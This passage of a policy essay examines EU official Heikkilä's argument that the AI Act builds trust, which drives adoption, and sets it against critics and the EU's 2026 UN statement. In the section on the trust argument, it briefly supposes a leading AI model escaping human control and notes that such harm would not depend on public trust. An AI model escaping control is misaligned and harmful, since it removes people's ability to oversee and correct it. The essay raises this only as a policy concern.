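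An audience member at the forum asked how governing AI compares with governing the internet. Heikkilä replied that AI needs its own approach because it also runs in robots, vehicles and other equipment. He had run the Commission's robotics unit for years, which may be why he thought of these examples.

A week later, Heikkilä gave a keynote in São Paulo on the AI Act and Europe's plan to become an "AI Continent", according to EEAS's *EU-LAC Digital Alliance* (2025), an account by the EU's diplomatic service. Officials from the EU, Latin America and the Caribbean were meeting there from 1 to 3 July to discuss AI and online platforms. The keynote was of practical use to some of the roughly 115 participants, because Brazil and Chile were working on their own AI legislation.

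The other half of his keynote's subject was industrial policy. In its *AI Continent Action Plan*, published in April 2025, the European Commission calls the EU "committed and determined to become a global leader in Artificial Intelligence". Covering both the law and the growth plan suits an official who spent much of his career funding AI research. The diplomatic service reports the keynote's topic but doesn't quote from it, so it isn't known whether he discussed severe risks.

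The São Paulo keynote is his latest known public speech. He gave the earliest relevant one, a 30-minute keynote called *The EU AI Strategy*, at a symposium on AI in industry, science and society on 11 September 2023, seven weeks before the Bletchley summit.

### The argument from trust

In Geneva, Heikkilä answered the question about measuring the Act's success by naming some things that officials could count, such as the systems that pass their checks and receive the CE marking, or the entries in the EU's register. But he thought the most important sign of success would be "hard to measure", according to Digital Watch. This was trust, and his reasoning went as follows:

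1. The Act's safeguards will increase people's trust in AI systems.
2. People need to trust AI before they will take it up.
3. They need to take it up before anyone can enjoy the benefits.

The ITU quotes Heikkilä as calling trust "the sine qua non for uptake", meaning that there is no uptake without it. Trust alone is not sufficient, however. A hospital may trust software and still not buy it because it has no money or no staff to run it.

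The claim that the Act will increase trust is a prediction, and Heikkilä offered no evidence for it in Geneva. The figures he listed wouldn't measure trust. A large number of CE markings would show that companies were complying, but not that patients and doctors had more trust in AI. Surveys taken before and after the rules apply would be a better test, though it would be hard to separate the Act's effect from the effect of everything else people hear about AI.

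Trust is also useful only if the systems deserve it. If the checks miss a serious flaw in the tumour software, the CE marking could make things worse by leading more hospitals to rely on the software. Heikkilä's argument therefore depends on the checks being good, which is a technical question. The interim report, published less than two weeks earlier, covers at length the difficulty of testing general-purpose AI.

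Heikkilä also sees adoption as the source of AI's benefits, while the International AI Safety Report describes wide adoption as the source of a class of risks. The two views are compatible, since a technology can do more good and more harm as it spreads, but his argument covers only the benefits.

The argument also has little bearing on the most severe risks. If a leading model escaped human control, the harm wouldn't depend on whether the public had trusted it. Heikkilä's own view of this scenario can't be inferred from the argument, because someone who considers it far-fetched can accept all three steps, and so can someone who is very worried about it but finds it easier to persuade governments and companies by talking about trust.

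### Does regulation help or hinder adoption?

Critics of the trust argument point out that rules can also slow adoption. Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's director of privacy and AI policy, made a similar argument on a panel with Heikkilä at the Internet Governance Forum. According to Digital Watch, she warned that fragmented rules were a risk for companies developing technology for the whole world. She wanted governments to connect and implement their existing frameworks instead of agreeing on more principles. If each market has different requirements, a company may release a product late in some of them, or not at all, which would delay or prevent adoption there.

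Heikkilä answered that the frameworks have more in common than their number suggests, since many are based on risk. Together with his estimate that most AI systems are unaffected, this is a reasonable answer for a small company selling ordinary software, but it is less convincing for Meta, which develops general-purpose models and is subject to the part of the Act written for them. Meta also has an obvious commercial interest in lighter rules, though this doesn't make Claybaugh wrong about the costs.

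Adoption may also depend less on trust than on whether the available products are useful. LUT University (2025), in Finland, argues that Europe can gain an advantage from smaller AI models built for particular industries, rather than competing purely on scale. This is compatible with Heikkilä's claim, which was only that trust is necessary. But if companies lack software that fits their work, the Act could raise trust and still have little effect on adoption.

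The history of chatbots fits his argument about trust less well. ChatGPT spread rapidly from the end of 2022, well before the AI Act was law, so its users either trusted it without the Act's safeguards or were happy to use it without much trust. The argument is more plausible for hospitals, banks and public authorities, which have to answer for their mistakes and can't try out a tool as casually as someone writing an email.

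The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, trade unions and other groups, argued in *Apply AI Strategy* (2026) that Europe should make reliability and trustworthiness its defining strengths in a global race driven by speed and scale. On this view, AI rules help European companies sell something their faster rivals don't offer. The committee didn't think trust would be enough, and it also called for swift action to speed up the use of AI, especially in smaller companies.

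In June 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, was also trying to make Europe more competitive while upholding its technology rules, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). It is still unclear whether the two goals are compatible, and Heikkilä's remarks don't contain the evidence to settle the question.

### The EU's official position in July 2026

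The EU has spoken much more directly about scientific evidence than Heikkilä has. Roberto Viola, the head of DG Connect, delivered a statement on behalf of the EU and its member states at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The text, EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), is an official position, so it is not evidence of Heikkilä's personal views, even though he works in Viola's department.

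The EU argued that "the political debate on AI is currently outpacing the empirical one". It said governments were making important decisions, or avoiding them, on the basis of projections, advocacy and competitive pressure. It wanted the UN's scientific panel to give them a common factual baseline, and considered it critical that the panel could work free of outside influence. The statement doesn't mention the International AI Safety Report, probably because it was made at a UN meeting that had the UN panel's own findings to discuss.

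The EU said that only "rigorous, peer-reviewed, independent, internationally validated evidence" provides a solid basis for policy. The looser rule for Bengio's report, which doesn't require peer review, seems more practical for AI. Peer review can take many months, so a government that insisted on the EU's standard would often be reading about models that companies had already replaced. The EU itself noted that frontier AI was gaining capabilities that had been unimaginable weeks earlier.

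The statement covers the risks of harm to children, attacks on power grids and financial instability, as well as AI's energy and water use and the threat to artists and journalists. It warns against a race in which countries or companies pursue advances at any cost. It doesn't name biological weapons or loss of control, and it mentions biotechnology only as an area where AI is useful.

The EU also made the trust argument there, in nearly the form Heikkilä gave it two years earlier, saying there would be no innovation without adoption and "no adoption without trust in the technology". Since the EU uses this reasoning in official statements, his version in Geneva may have been the Commission's standard case for the Act. He may well believe it, but an official explaining his employer's law would probably have said much the same even if he didn't.
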